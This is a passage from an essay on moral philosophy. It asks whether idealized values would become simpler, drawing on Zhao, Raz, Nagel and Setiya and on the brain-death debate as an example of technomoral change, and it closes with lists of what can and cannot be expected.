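The result therefore depends on how far we trust our judgements, and Zhao thinks this partly explains why philosophers who believe in moral truth disagree. W. D. Ross thought our basic duties were as self-evident as mathematical axioms, and he kept several of them. Huemer thinks many intuitions come from bias, and is willing to revise more of them. Ross could also object to the calculation, because he didn't think injuring people might just as easily have been permissible.

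All of this assumes that there are moral facts for a theory to match. Zhao argues that people who deny this have no good reason to give up many firm judgements for a simpler theory. Convenience isn't a good reason, since people make most everyday moral judgements effortlessly, while a utilitarian would have to calculate consequences. Kagan has argued that a moral distinction, such as one based on skin colour, is arbitrary if no broader distinction explains it. Zhao replies that most people, even after thinking about it, accept some distinctions that no broader one explains, such as the one between friends and strangers, and that every justification has to end in such a distinction. The historical record supports him, since reformers persuaded most people to reject distinctions of race but not to give up their special concern for friends.

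If Zhao is right, the simplicity of idealized values depends partly on whether there are moral truths. A fully informed person who learned that there were none would lose her best reason for dropping judgements that don't fit general principles. She might drop them anyway. Zhao quotes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who wanted general principles because he wished to be "whole and interconnected". Zhao objects that a personal taste can't justify condemning people who don't share it. But idealized values are a person's own, and Bennett's would presumably include this wish.

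### Values that did not exist before

The discussion so far has assumed that people reflect on a fixed set of values. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2001), in *The Practice of Value*, argues that some values exist only because a social practice has sustained them. Before people composed, staged and attended operas, there was no excellence in opera. Such a value can outlast the practice. The practices that sustained Greek tragedy disappeared long ago, but its form of excellence still exists, and anyone can learn to recognize it. Raz says that a value, once it exists, bears on everything without restriction, so his view isn't relativism. The practices that create goods also create evils. For example, nobody could betray a friend if there were no friendship.

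If Raz is right, the number of values tends to grow, because new practices create values that remain after the practices end. An Athenian of Plato's time who reflected perfectly on everything he knew would not have ended up caring about opera. Our own idealized values would likewise leave out any values that future practices create.

Someone who expects simplification can answer that opera is one more way to produce beauty or enjoyment. Raz himself says that people put general values into practice through more specific ones, as when a country shows its respect for freedom by upholding the rule of law. One test of this answer is whether someone who values beauty and knows everything about voices and theatres, but has never heard of opera, could work out its standards. She could work out that the singers should be in tune, but hardly that a dying heroine may stop the action for a long aria.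 Much of what opera adds is convention, like the meaning of drawn curtains for privacy, and conventions make a description of values longer without adding a base principle.

Nagel extends the idea to moral truth. In *Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress* (2023), he describes morality as a pluralistic system that develops over time, and contrasts this with the gradual recognition of one timeless principle, such as impartial benevolence. He thinks some norms become available only after people have lived through earlier institutions. Because he holds that a moral truth must rest on reasons accessible to the people it applies to, he concludes that only some advances in moral knowledge are discoveries of what was true all along.

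Nagel's example is human rights, according to Setiya's *Reflections of a Moral Realist* (2023). The ancient Greeks could have recognized that slavery was unjust, but they could not have formed the idea of rights owed to people outside their state before a global system of states existed. Setiya asks why we shouldn't say that the truth was always there and that nobody could blame the Greeks for missing it. The answer makes little difference for idealized values, because either way people need concepts they can't get by thinking harder about the ones they have.

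Setiya thinks people may now need new concepts to think about future populations. The best-developed theories imply that trillions of mediocre lives would be better than billions of blissful ones. People with the habit Dai describes would accept this conclusion because it follows from a pattern that fits their other judgements. Setiya thinks they should keep their judgement against it and look for better concepts.

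Technology can also force people to refine their values by separating things that had always gone together, an example of what philosophers of technology call technomoral change. Until the 1950s, a patient whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and the heart stopped within minutes. Mechanical ventilators then let doctors keep the heart beating. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that patients whose brains had permanently stopped functioning be considered dead, partly to let doctors end treatment and partly because of disputes over organs for transplant. Most countries adopted some version of this standard. But Japan's 1997 law applied it only to patients who had agreed in writing to donate their organs, and New Jersey exempts people who object on religious grounds.

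People had always believed in protecting the living, but had rarely needed to say whether that meant protecting a beating heart or a mind. Few had noticed that their principle left this question open. The ventilator forced them to choose, and they disagreed. Contraception, by contrast, simplified morality by undercutting some of the old rules about sex. We therefore can't assume that new technology will always make morality more complex, but it is likely to keep raising questions that existing values don't answer.

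### What we can and can't expect

These expectations apply to people who start with values like those of present-day societies and who reflect in contact with others. From the record we can expect that:

- Birth will not settle whether one person may own another, although British pressure explains part of the present agreement against slavery.
- People will give up some things they value for their own sake, as many did with family honour even though it fitted the rest of their outlook.
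- Most people will keep several considerations without a fixed order of priority, as the commissioners who wrote the Belmont Report did.
- People will agree on norms more readily than on the reasons for them, as the delegates in Maritain's story did about human rights.
- New circumstances will force people to make distinctions they have never needed, as the ventilator did with death.

We can't tell from the record:

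- How many base principles one person would keep after much longer reflection, since philosophers with whole careers behind them still hold rival theories.
- Whether people would end in the same place, since Australia and Pakistan have moved in opposite directions on obedience in children.
- Whether animals' interests will ever count as much as people's, given votes like the Swiss one on factory farming.
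- Whether concern for species, such as New Zealanders' concern for the kākāpō, will last as a separate value.
- Whether values that people have dropped will stay dropped, since many Republicans have recently turned against same-sex relations again.
- What people will care about once there are new practices to care about, since nobody in ancient Athens could have predicted opera.
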